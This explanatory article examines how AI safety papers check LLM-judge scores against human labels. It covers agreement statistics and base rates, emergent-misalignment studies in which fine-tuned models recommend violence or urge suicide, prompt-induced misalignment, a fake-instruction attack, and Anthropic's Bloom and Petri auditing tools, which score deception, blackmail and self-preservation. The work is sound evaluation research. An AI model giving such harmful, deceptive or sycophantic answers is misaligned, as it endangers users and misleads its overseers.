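# How safety papers check automated judge scores against human judgment

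## What an LLM judge is and what a human check measures

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt or train to score or label another model's outputs. In AI safety research, the labels tend to be words like "harmful", "misaligned" or "deceptive", and the share of outputs that receive them is often a paper's main result. Judges make mistakes, so researchers commonly do a human check, in which people label some of the same outputs and the two sets of labels are compared. Many papers cover the check in a sentence or a short appendix and report a single percentage. How informative that percentage is depends on how the researchers ran the check and how common the bad behaviour is. When the behaviour is rare, a judge that agrees with people 95% of the time can still produce a rate twice as high as theirs.

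*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the method. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the better of two chatbot answers to open-ended questions, and compared its choices with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The votes were about helpfulness. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had largely neglected safety, but expected that a modified prompt would work for honesty and harmlessness. Safety researchers have since modified the prompt many times, but the 85% figure does not carry over to a judge with a new prompt and a new kind of output to assess.

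The main reasons to use judges anyway are cost and volume. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, study how training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. One experiment in their appendix has 20 training conditions, three models per condition, two system prompts and eight questions, with 100 sampled answers to each question, for a total of 96,000 answers. A person who spent one minute on each would need 1,600 hours. In safety work, a judge also spares staff from reading thousands of outputs that may encourage self-harm, praise genocide or give instructions for violence.

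### From a transcript to a headline rate

The judge receives a prompt containing the question, the tested model's answer and a rubric, and it returns a label or a number, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and many judges' scores are averages of the possible numbers, weighted by those probabilities. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives an example in which the judge puts 60% on "30" and 40% on "40", so the score is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34.

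Some answers should not get a score, for instance because the tested model refused the request. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the judge can return a refusal marker instead of a number. An answer counts as a refusal when the judge assigns more probability to the marker than to all the numbers combined. If the judge assigns too little probability to either, the researchers drop the answer from the main analysis and report it separately. Decisions like these change the denominator of the final rate.

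A threshold then turns scores into labels. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence minimum excludes gibberish, which a judge may give a low alignment score. Without that minimum, the misalignment rate would rise whenever a model became less fluent. Bloom, an automated testing tool from Anthropic, uses a ten-point scale for how strongly a behaviour is present, and its "elicitation rate" is the share of test conversations that score 7 or more.

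Two models with the same average score can have different elicitation rates, because the rate counts only conversations whose scores reach a threshold. Suppose one model scores 6 in every conversation, and another scores 2 in half of them and 10 in the rest. Both average 6, but their elicitation rates are 0% and 50%. The threshold also determines which judge errors affect the rate. If the threshold for alignment is 30 and the judge gives an answer 32 where a person would give 28, the label changes. If the judge gives 95 where a person would give 80, the error is larger but doesn't affect the rate. A check on scores and a check on labels can therefore give quite different results for the same judge.

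### The six choices in a human check

Anyone who checks a judge against people has to settle six things, whether or not the paper reports them.

1. Which outputs to sample. A random draw describes the whole set but may contain almost no positives, that is, outputs with the bad behaviour. A stratified sample, with fixed numbers of judged-safe and judged-unsafe outputs, contains more of them and needs reweighting afterwards. Some authors sample nothing: *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* relies on human validation in two earlier papers.

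2. How many outputs to read. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, reports 180 comparisons between judge and humans. They come from 90 distinct outputs, each with two human readers, and it is mainly the 90 that limits how precise the result can be.

3. Who reads. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated 0.55 with those of three experts and 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers (1 would be a perfect match in pattern, 0 none). The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since each of them predicted the others' ratings at about 0.62. They were apparently rating something else. The experts also had a second round in which they saw each other's scores, so expertise may not be the whole cause. Still, "agrees with humans"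 is an incomplete statement until the authors say which humans.

4. What the readers can see. When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's judgment. The voters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Readers who see the verdict before they decide may well lean the same way, which is the reason for blinding.

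5. Which statistic to report. The usual candidates are an agreement rate, Cohen's kappa and a correlation, and they can give very different impressions of one and the same set of labels.

6. What to do about the errors. Authors can rewrite the judge's prompt, relabel the outputs, correct the headline rate, or print the agreement figure and leave the rate as it was.

### The two-by-two table

When judge and human both give yes-or-no labels, every checked output falls into one of four cells.

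| | Human: positive | Human: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: positive | true positives (TP) | false positives (FP) |
| Judge: negative | false negatives (FN) | true negatives (TN) |

Write N for the total. The agreement statistics are all functions of the four counts.

| Statistic | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | (TP + TN) / N | share of outputs with the same label from both |
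| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | share of human positives that the judge catches |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | share of human negatives that the judge clears |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of judge positives that humans confirm |
| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be |

In the formula for kappa, p_o is the agreement rate and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce. To get p_e, keep the share of positives that each rater hands out and imagine that the two raters label independently of each other. They then agree on "positive" with a probability equal to the product of their two positive shares, and on "negative" with the product of their two negative shares:

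p_e = [(TP + FP)(TP + FN) + (FN + TN)(FP + TN)] / N²

By convention, these checks treat the human label as correct, even though people also disagree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA*, pairs of people agreed on 88.9% of outputs, only slightly more often than people agreed with the judge (86.7%).

One more quantity follows from the table, and papers seldom print it. The judge's rate of positives minus the human rate equals (FP − FN) / N. If the errors balance, the headline rate survives them; if they run one way, it does not. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal question answering, is unusual in printing all four cells, so the effect is visible. Take a wrong answer as the positive. Judge and humans both marked 27.1% of answers wrong and both marked 61.2% right, for an agreement rate of 88.3%. Of the remainder, the judge failed 10.8% that people passed and passed only 0.9% that people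 failed. The judge's labels therefore give an error rate of 37.9% where the human labels give 28.0%. Kappa between judge and humans, recomputed from the cells, is 0.74. (The paper also reports a kappa of 0.88, but that one compares two of its authors with each other.)

The same table shows why authors have to say which label is positive. The judge's precision is 72% (27.1 / 37.9) if "wrong" is the positive label and 99% (61.2 / 62.1) if "right" is.

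### One judge at different base rates

The base rate is the share of outputs that are truly positive. For example, a judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity might score 2,000 outputs.

At a base rate of 50%, 2,000 outputs include 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives. The judge correctly flags 950 positives and wrongly flags 50 negatives, so the agreement rate is (950 + 950) / 2,000 = 95%. It flags 1,000 outputs in all, or 50%, which matches the base rate. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90.

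At a base rate of 5% there are 100 positives and 1,900 negatives. The judge catches 95 positives and misses 5. It also flags 5% of the negatives, which is another 95. In total it flags 190 outputs, or 9.5%, and half of those flags are wrong. The agreement rate is (95 + 1,805) / 2,000, still 95%. Chance agreement has risen to 0.095 × 0.05 + 0.905 × 0.95 = 0.8645, because two raters who nearly always answer "negative" will nearly always agree. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.8645) / (1 − 0.8645) = 0.63.

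| Base rate | 50% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP / FP / FN / TN | 950 / 50 / 50 / 950 | 95 / 95 / 5 / 1,805 | 19 / 99 / 1 / 1,881 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Rate from the judge's labels | 50% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Precision | 95% | 50% | 16% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.26 |

The judge is equally good in all three columns, and only the outputs differ. At a base rate of 5%, a program that labelled every output negative would also reach 95% agreement, with a sensitivity and kappa of zero.

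Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, state the general relation, which with b for the base rate reads:

judged rate = sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)

This judge would still give a model that never misbehaves a score of 5%, and on average it overestimates any true rate below 50%. Solving the equation for b gives a corrected rate. In safety papers, the true rate is often well below 50% because only a few outputs are bad. The problem is worst when researchers check the judge on an even mix of positives and negatives and then use it where positives are rare. They can then report a correctly computed kappa of 0.90 next to a misalignment rate nearly twice the true one.

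Statisticians disagree about whether kappa's dependence on the base rate is a fault. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three people classify 57 clinical trials. They agreed 84% of the time on whether a trial randomised individuals or communities, but kappa was 0.04 because nearly every trial randomised individuals. Zec and colleagues call this a paradox and recommend another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.88. For two raters and two labels, AC1 replaces p_e with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' positive shares. In the worked example, AC1 rises from 0.90 at a base rate of 50% to 0.94 at 5%, even though precision falls by half. Kappa falls, which makes it more useful to a reader who wants to know whether the flagged outputs are really bad.

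Kappa can fall below zero even when agreement is high, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* points out. If the judge and the human each flag one output in a hundred, but not the same one, they agree on 98% of outputs, yet kappa is −0.01 because they have no positives in common.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) raise a different complaint in *Balanced Accuracy*. They want a measure of the judge that doesn't change with the base rate, and they propose Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. (Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, carries the same information.) The difference between two models' judged rates is J times the difference between their true rates. J is 0.90 in every column of the table above. However, it stays constant only if sensitivity and specificity do, and a judge may miss one model's misbehaviour more often than another's.

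Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 labelled outputs, of which 8.3% are safety violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and judge B catches 57%, but B has the higher agreement rate, 90% against 85%, because it raises fewer false alarms. Kappa, recomputed from the counts, is also higher for B, at 0.42 against 0.38. Youden's J is higher for A, at 0.61 against 0.49, and Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge. That seems right for comparing models. But the violation rate is 19.6% by A's labels and 11.6% by B's, so an author who wants a single uncorrected rate for one model would get closer to the true 8.3% with B.

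### Raw agreement and kappa in published figures

The gap between percent agreement and kappa depends partly on how evenly the sample is split between categories. *EUDAIMONIA* reports 86.7% agreement between judge and humans and a kappa of 0.71. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives p_e = 0.54, so the checked outputs were not far from an even mix. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 and attributes the gap to one category dominating the data. But balanced data can produce almost the same gap. Two raters who each use two labels equally often agree by chance half the time, and 80% agreement then gives a kappa of 0.60.

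The largest comparison, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), ran 21 judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the question set from Zheng and colleagues, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw agreement. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, and about 10 on RewardBench, where each pair has one preferred answer.

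Chance agreement cannot explain the whole gap between the agreement rate and kappa on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. The benchmark has three labels (first answer better, second better, tie), and with the chance baseline of one third that they use, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their agreement rate leaves out items that people called a tie, but their kappa seems to include them. In the 2023 figures, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them, and 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49 with the same baseline. By this estimate, ties account for about half of the gap. Printing kappa beside the agreement rate is still good advice, provided that both cover the same items.

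The study also found that a judge's performance on one benchmark was a poor guide to its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge can also be consistent without being right. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.99 over repeated runs, the highest of the judges tested for reliability, yet its verdicts depended heavily on which answer came first. Repeated runs therefore don't measure whether a judge agrees with people.

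### Correlation

For scores rather than labels, authors often report a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of judge and human scores fall on a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank, so it measures only how closely the judge and human agree on the order of the outputs. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an output's two ranks and n is the number of outputs.

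Adding a constant to every score leaves both correlations unchanged. Suppose people would give five answers alignment scores of 10, 20, 25, 40 and 80, and the judge scores each one 15 points higher. Both correlations are 1. But if answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned, people find three misaligned answers and the judge finds one. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45.

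Correlations between averages make a judge look even more accurate, because errors on single outputs partly cancel. *FindLink* (2026), on a system that assesses connections between scientific findings, reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between judge and human averages for 12 systems. Yet one of the 12, Hunyuan-7B, got 3.48 out of 5 from people and 2.25 from the judge. A correlation like that supports a claim that one system is better than another. It does not test whether the judge's scores are right at the threshold for counting an output as misbehavior, which they need to be for a claim that a model misbehaves in a stated percentage of cases.

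## Emergent misalignment and the manual check described in one sentence

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a small, specialised dataset. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. On eight questions they had selected for interesting behaviour, about 20% of the answers were misaligned. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%, according to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

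These rates come from a GPT-4o judge that scores each answer in two separate passes, which *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes in detail. One pass returns an alignment score from 0 to 100, or the label CODE (for code unrelated to the question) or REFUSAL. The other returns a coherence score on the same scale. Answers with a label or a coherence score below 50 are excluded, and the rate is the share of remaining answers with an alignment score below the usual threshold of 30.

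Later papers use altered versions of this procedure, so a human check of one version does not automatically cover the others. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) keeps the original rubrics but counts an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 50, and drops it only if its coherence score is below 30. A coherent answer with an alignment score of 40 is therefore misaligned in that paper but not under the usual rule. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* keeps the usual thresholds but takes its prompts from a follow-up study. Those prompts briefly describe the two ends of each scale and leave the middle undefined.

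### The exchange with the referees

Nature published the referees' reports and the authors' replies as a *Peer Review File*. Referee 1 observed that the paper relied heavily on automated scoring, but called this reasonable "given the high reliability of current frontier models" and added that the authors had validated it. Referee 2 wanted the GPT-4o judge compared with other judges and with people, because LLM judges have biases. The same referee listed a better judge, "tested against a human annotator at the very least", among the minor improvements.

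The authors replied that they knew judges to be noisy, and described two checks. In the first, they gave a model without safety training a system prompt that demanded either evil behaviour or helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and the judge's scores separated the two conditions. In the second, they read answers themselves. They described this check in one sentence: "our own assessment broadly agrees with ratings given by the judges", apart from some failure cases listed in an appendix. They also pointed to a follow-up study that used a stricter rubric and still found the effect.

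Their last argument was that "the exact quantification of the effect is not that important". They reasoned that the model clearly gives some misaligned answers, and that a model that urges users towards suicide is dangerous even if it rarely does so. They answered the request for a human annotator by referring back to this reply. Neither referee mentioned the judge again. In the second round, Referee 1 recommended acceptance, and Referee 2's remaining objections were about novelty, terminology and missing analysis.

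The reply settles only part of one of the six choices in a human check, by identifying the authors as the readers. It does not state how many answers they read, how they chose them, how many of the authors did the reading, whether they could see the judge's scores at the time, or what statistic "broadly agrees" is based on. It also does not mention any change to the published rates because of the failure cases. Its description of the check would fit both someone who skimmed thirty answers next to their scores and objected to two, and a team that labelled 500 answers blind and found a kappa of 0.8.

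The test with the two system prompts is better documented, but it is easy because the judge only has to tell a model playing a villain from one on its best behaviour. The fine-tuned models give mostly harmless answers, and the judge has to count the few harmful ones. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It would separate the two system prompts almost perfectly. But false alarms would account for about 1.6 points of a reported misalignment rate of 20%, and about 2 points of a reported rate of 3%. Referee 2 noted that every model except GPT-4o was at around 3% or less on the questions fixed in advance.

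Emergent Misalignment could have defended its judge's scores more strongly with its control models. One control was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, except that the user had asked for it to be insecure, and the effect did not appear. A judge that flagged 2% of harmless answers would have reported about 2% for that model too. Low rates in controls therefore put an upper limit on the judge's false alarm rate, provided that the judge is equally likely to flag a harmless answer from either model. One way to test that assumption is to read the answers.

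The authors' argument about quantification holds up for their main claim, because showing that a behaviour exists takes less checking than measuring its rate. But other researchers have since used the judge for finer measurements. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* relies on human validation from two papers, one of which is the original study. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* labels a training checkpoint "dangerous" if its misalignment rate on 72 questions is above 6%. With one scoreable answer to each question, four misaligned answers give 5.6% and five give 6.9%, so one answer wrongly judged misaligned can change the label.

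### One set of answers, three judges

*Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, a 2026 blog post, reports a retest of a published model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Those researchers had found a misalignment rate of about 21.5%, using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as the judge. The post's author could no longer get that version through Microsoft's Azure service, so he or she used the November 2024 version to score 400 newly generated answers and found a rate of 9.85%. Both the answers and the judge had changed, so either or both could explain the drop.

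The author then kept the 400 answers fixed and had two open-weight models score them as well.

| Judge | Answers counted as misaligned | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 39 of 396 | 9.85% |
| GPT-OSS | 23 of 400 | 5.75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 400 | 0.50% |

The differences in these rates come from the judges alone. The highest rate is about twenty times the lowest. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model and perhaps a poor choice for the task, but even without it the rates differ by a factor of 1.7.

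An agreement rate would hide most of this. If all three judges scored the same 396 answers, and their flags overlapped as much as the counts allow, then GPT-4o flagged everything the other two flagged. In that case, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B agree on 91% of answers, with a kappa of 0.09, and GPT-4o and GPT-OSS agree on 96%, with a kappa of 0.72. Any smaller overlap would lower these figures.

To find out which judge was more accurate, the author labelled 100 of the answers by hand. The sample favoured answers that a judge had flagged, answers on which the judges disagreed, and scores near the threshold. An answer counted as a positive only if it was misaligned, coherent and sensible for an AI assistant. Against these labels, GPT-4o had high precision but missed some positives, GPT-OSS was more conservative, and Llama-3.1-8B was "almost unusably conservative". These results suggest that the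 true rate for these answers is above 9.85%. The audit can't be used to estimate how far above, because the author deliberately picked hard cases, which are a poor guide to the other 300 answers.

The author acknowledges that the audit covers one model and one set of answers, with one annotator, and warns against treating the labels as ground truth. The author also states that the post does not refute emergent misalignment, since the original study had controls and additional benchmarks. The audit spreadsheet is public and includes the human labels and every judge's scores, so anyone who disagrees with a label can change it and recompute the results. This is more than the Nature reply offered, though the audit is a much smaller project.

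The author proposes that future work use a fixed version of an open-weight judge and a separate rubric for each question. The rubric for what the model would do as ruler of the world, for example, would cover coercion and suppression of dissent, so that the judge doesn't mark down policies just for being odd. Both proposals seem sensible. The author would also limit manual reading to disagreements and near-threshold scores, which is riskier. If all the judges made the same mistake and their scores were far from the threshold, nobody would read those answers.

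Judges have agreed more closely in other comparisons than they did on the financial model. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three large models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o) score 154 answers, and the kappas between pairs ranged from 0.86 to 0.92. Schreiber and Goldstein compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 completions and found a kappa of 0.65. But none of these figures measures agreement with a person, and Liu and colleagues point out that agreement among judges demonstrates consistency, not validity.

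### What the judge counts as emergent

A judge can also apply its rubric correctly and still count the wrong thing. Students at Georgia Tech fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on ordinary datasets that weren't meant to be harmful, such as fiction, customer support and database queries. They asked each model the 48 fixed questions 15 times and had GPT-4o score the answers in the usual way. Several models showed emergent misalignment by this measure, so the students read the answers themselves.

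Many of the replies marked as misaligned were not what the students had in mind. When a user asked about going diving without a course, the model trained on fiction produced a rambling monologue in the style of its training data. The model trained on database queries answered ordinary questions in SQL, a language for querying databases, and the judge marked such replies as misaligned. The original rubric has a CODE label meant for these answers, but it apparently was not applied to all of them. The customer-support model assured a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet, which the students attributed to ignorance about electricity.

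They argue that misalignment is emergent only if the model seems to have taken on a different personality. They count a writing style that carries over from the training data into unrelated answers as ordinary overfitting, and a wrong fact from a small model as a lack of ability. They rewrote the judge's prompt to describe the fine-tuning data and these distinctions. The measured rates fell, and among the ordinary datasets, only finance and fiction still produced a trace of emergent misalignment, on some kinds of question.

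The new prompt includes the fact that the model was trained on fiction, so the judge may excuse a harmful answer because it reads like fiction. The students' evidence against this is a manual inspection of samples, which they too describe in one sentence. They also used a 4-billion-parameter model and harmless data, so their reading does not show that the insecure-code results contain the same artefacts. Still, they found that harmless answers from a fine-tuned model can look quite different from those of a control, whereas the argument from low rates in controls assumes that the two look similar.

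A standard human check would probably not have exposed the problem. People asked whether the answer about the electrical outlet was harmful would say yes, as the judge did, but the answer would still be poor evidence that the model's character had changed. The check tests only whether people and the judge apply the label the same way, so it can't show whether the label fits the claim.

Referee 2 for *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* complained that the term "misalignment" was not well defined. The paper's supplementary information treats the term as straightforward, on the grounds that the models' outputs are clearly not aligned with human values. That is surely right for an answer that recommends violence. The outlet answer is harder to classify, but a misalignment rate counts both in the same way.

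### A blinded check of 320 answers

Liu and colleagues used almost the same measure and documented their check far more fully. They studied whether a prompt alone, without fine-tuning, can make a model misaligned. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful advice, either as examples of how an assistant had answered or as documents to consult, and then asked it unrelated questions. With risky financial advice, 30.6% of answers were misaligned when the advice came as examples and 0.6% when it came as documents. With advice on extreme sports, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers.

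The human check used a random sample of 80 of the 640 answers in each of the four conditions. Two annotators independently labelled all 320, seeing the question and the answer but not the condition or the judge's verdict. They disagreed on six answers, for a kappa of 0.92, and a third annotator, also blind to the condition and the verdict, settled those six.

The judge had a sensitivity of 85.1%, a specificity of 98.9% and a precision of 93.0% against the settled human labels. These percentages and the rates for each condition together determine every entry in the table.

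| | Human: misaligned | Human: not misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: misaligned | 40 | 3 |
| Judge: not misaligned | 7 | 270 |

The agreement rate is 310 / 320 = 96.9% and kappa is 0.87, both as published. The judge flagged 43 answers (13.4% of the sample) and the humans flagged 47 (14.7%). These figures need no reweighting because the researchers drew one answer in eight from every condition.

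The pooled table makes the judge look slightly better than it is, because half of the sample comes from the document conditions, where bad behaviour was almost absent. The judge flagged none of those answers and the humans flagged one. In the 160 answers that followed examples, the judge flagged 40 of the 46 answers that humans had flagged, and all three of its false positives were in this group. Kappa for those answers alone is 0.86. The judge therefore works well where the bad behaviour is common, which the pooled figures alone could not show.

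The judge's labels and the human labels also lead to the same conclusion when the conditions are compared. For finance, the gap between examples and documents is 27.5 points by the judge's labels and 31.3 by the human labels. For sports, it is 26.3 and 25.0.

Liu and colleagues ran another audit to check whether the judge did as well in their other experiments, where, for example, they told the model outright to continue the pattern of the harmful advice or attacked it with fake instructions. One person, who could not see the condition, labelled 80 answers. The annotator confirmed all 14 answers the judge had flagged and found 20 more that it had missed. The judge's sensitivity was therefore 14 / 34, or 41%, compared with 85% in the earlier audit. Kappa, recomputed from the counts, is 0.45.

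The sample deliberately included ten difficult answers, which the judge had cleared but which were close to a threshold or had failed the coherence filter. These ten cannot explain the result. The sample also included seven answers because the judge had flagged them, which makes the judge look better. Excluding both groups, the judge caught 7 positives and missed between 10 and 20, so its sensitivity was 26% to 41%. The numbers are small and come from one reader, but the drop from 85% is too large to ignore.

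The judge also missed more misaligned answers in some conditions than in others. When Gemini was instructed to continue the pattern, the annotator labeled all 11 sampled answers misaligned and the judge labeled 2. When Grok 4.1 had the same instructions after a history of harmful assistant answers, the annotator labeled 2 of 6 misaligned and the judge labeled 1. The judge's labels therefore understate the difference between the two models. Liu and colleagues left their published rates unchanged and described them as conservative. That is reasonable for the claim that such instructions cause misalignment, but less so if the rates are quoted as estimates of how often the models misbehave.

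### A human check with known sampling rates

The last example, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that replaces the single misalignment rate with separate scores for eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. It addresses some of the students' objections by leaving out questions on the same topic as the fine-tuning data, comparing most fine-tuned models with a control trained on the same prompts with harmless answers, and measuring loss of ability separately.

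One annotator labelled 425 answers blind so that the researchers could choose judges. As in the financial-advice audit, the researchers wanted many hard cases, but they drew theirs from defined groups of known size, so each label stands for a known number of answers. They defined most of the groups by the scores two earlier judges had given the answers.

| Group | Answers in group | Labelled | Answers per label |
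|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | 1,924 | 31 | 62 |
| Score readable only with difficulty | 20,935 | 41 | 511 |
| No usable score | 1,433 | 33 | 43 |
| Failed the coherence filter | 25,623 | 80 | 320 |
| Earlier judges disagreed strongly | 17,403 | 80 | 218 |
| Both earlier judges: aligned | 73,790 | 80 | 922 |
| Both earlier judges: misaligned | 48,075 | 80 | 601 |

An unweighted kappa treats all labels equally, so it describes the judge on a sample with far too many hard cases. The weighted kappa multiplies each label by the number in the last column, so a label from the group that both earlier judges scored as aligned counts about 15 times as much as a label from the clear refusals. The result approximates the judge's agreement with the annotator over the answers as they occurred. It covers about three quarters of them, because it excludes the answers without a usable score and another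 62,802 that fit none of the groups and were not sampled.

| Candidate judge | Kappa, unweighted (95% interval) | Kappa, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.74 (0.64–0.83) | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.68 (0.58–0.78) | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 (0.52–0.73) | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.62 (0.51–0.73) | 0.53 |

The intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the labelled answers, recomputes kappa for each sample and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of results. Weighting lowered kappa for every candidate, which is surprising because it reduces the influence of the hard cases. The drop probably came from a few disagreements in the two large groups on which the earlier judges had agreed, because each answer in those groups has a large weight.

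Weighting also reduces precision. This comparison used only about 185 of the labels, and after weighting they carry as much information as a random sample of about 35. The weighted intervals are two to three times as wide as the unweighted ones and overlap for all candidates. The researchers therefore chose their judges by the unweighted figure and reported the weighted one as the estimate of agreement. This is a reasonable way to use the two figures, and readers can see both. The audit of the financial model could not have produced a weighted figure, because its author did not sample the hard cases at known rates.

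GPT-4o's kappa of about 0.62 is also the closest these studies come to a published human check of the original judge. It is only a rough guide, because EMERGE uses a specific rubric for each behaviour and puts different questions to different models. Still, "broadly agrees" would overstate the agreement that a kappa of 0.62 represents.

The final panel consists of Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini. On labelled answers not used to choose them, their average kappas with the human labels over the eight behaviours were 0.59 and 0.60. Their average kappa with each other was 0.80. This higher agreement suggests that the two judges share some errors, although the comparison is imperfect because the human labels cover an unusual number of hard cases. With only one annotator, it is also impossible to know how much of the gap comes from bad judging and how much from answers on which people would disagree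 too. Liu and colleagues could separate the two because they had a second annotator.

Agreement varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. The judges' kappas with the annotator were 1.00 and 0.72 on anti-human sentiment, but 0.44 and 0.36 on deception. Each behaviour had only about 22 labelled answers, so the intervals are wide. Deception was the behaviour that increased most in nine of the benchmark's thirteen fine-tuning datasets, so the benchmark's most prominent result depends on labels on which the judges and the annotator often disagreed.

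## Anthropic's auditing tools Bloom and Petri

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes two auditing tools, Bloom and Petri. Their judges score whole conversations, often with many turns and simulated tool use, whereas the emergent misalignment judges score single answers to short questions. People need much longer to read a conversation than a short answer, so checking a large sample by hand is slow.

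Petri, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, explores a model's behaviour broadly. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, called a seed. An auditor model acts out the scenario with the model under test (the target), playing the user and inventing the results of tool calls. A judge then scores the transcript on many dimensions, such as deception, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise). The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with over 170 seeds.

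*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that measures one behaviour at a time. From a description of the behaviour, Bloom generates scenarios, runs them with the target model and has a judge score each transcript. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10. Anthropic has since integrated Bloom into Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

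### Bloom's 40 hand-labelled transcripts

Gupta and colleagues kept revising the judge's instructions as they read transcripts and noticed mistakes in its scoring. Once the instructions were final, they labelled 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score the same 40 (the appendix gives the number as 12). Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75.

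Gupta and colleagues labelled the 40 transcripts themselves. They chose transcripts from across the score range, with a variety of targets, conversation lengths and settings, to cover 12 behaviours, including blackmail, sycophancy and self-promotion. They do not state how many of them labelled, whether any transcript had two readers, how many transcripts there were for each behaviour, or whether the labellers could see the judge's scores. They describe the labelling as independent, which could mean that the labellers ignored the judge, worked separately from each other, or both.

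With 40 transcripts, the approximate 95% interval is 0.75 to 0.92 for the correlation of 0.86, and 0.57 to 0.86 for Sonnet 4.5's correlation. The usual method converts a correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), or 0.164 for 40 transcripts. For r = 0.86, z is 1.293 with an interval of 0.971 to 1.616, which is then converted back to correlations. Both correlation intervals should be slightly wider because the formula was made for Pearson's r.

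The two intervals overlap, so it is uncertain which judge is better. Because both judges scored the same transcripts, a paired test would be more sensitive than comparing intervals, but its result depends on how strongly the two judges' scores correlate. Gupta and colleagues report only that these two judges agreed more than any other pair. By one common test, the difference would narrowly miss significance at the 5% level if the correlation were 0.75, and would reach it at 0.85.

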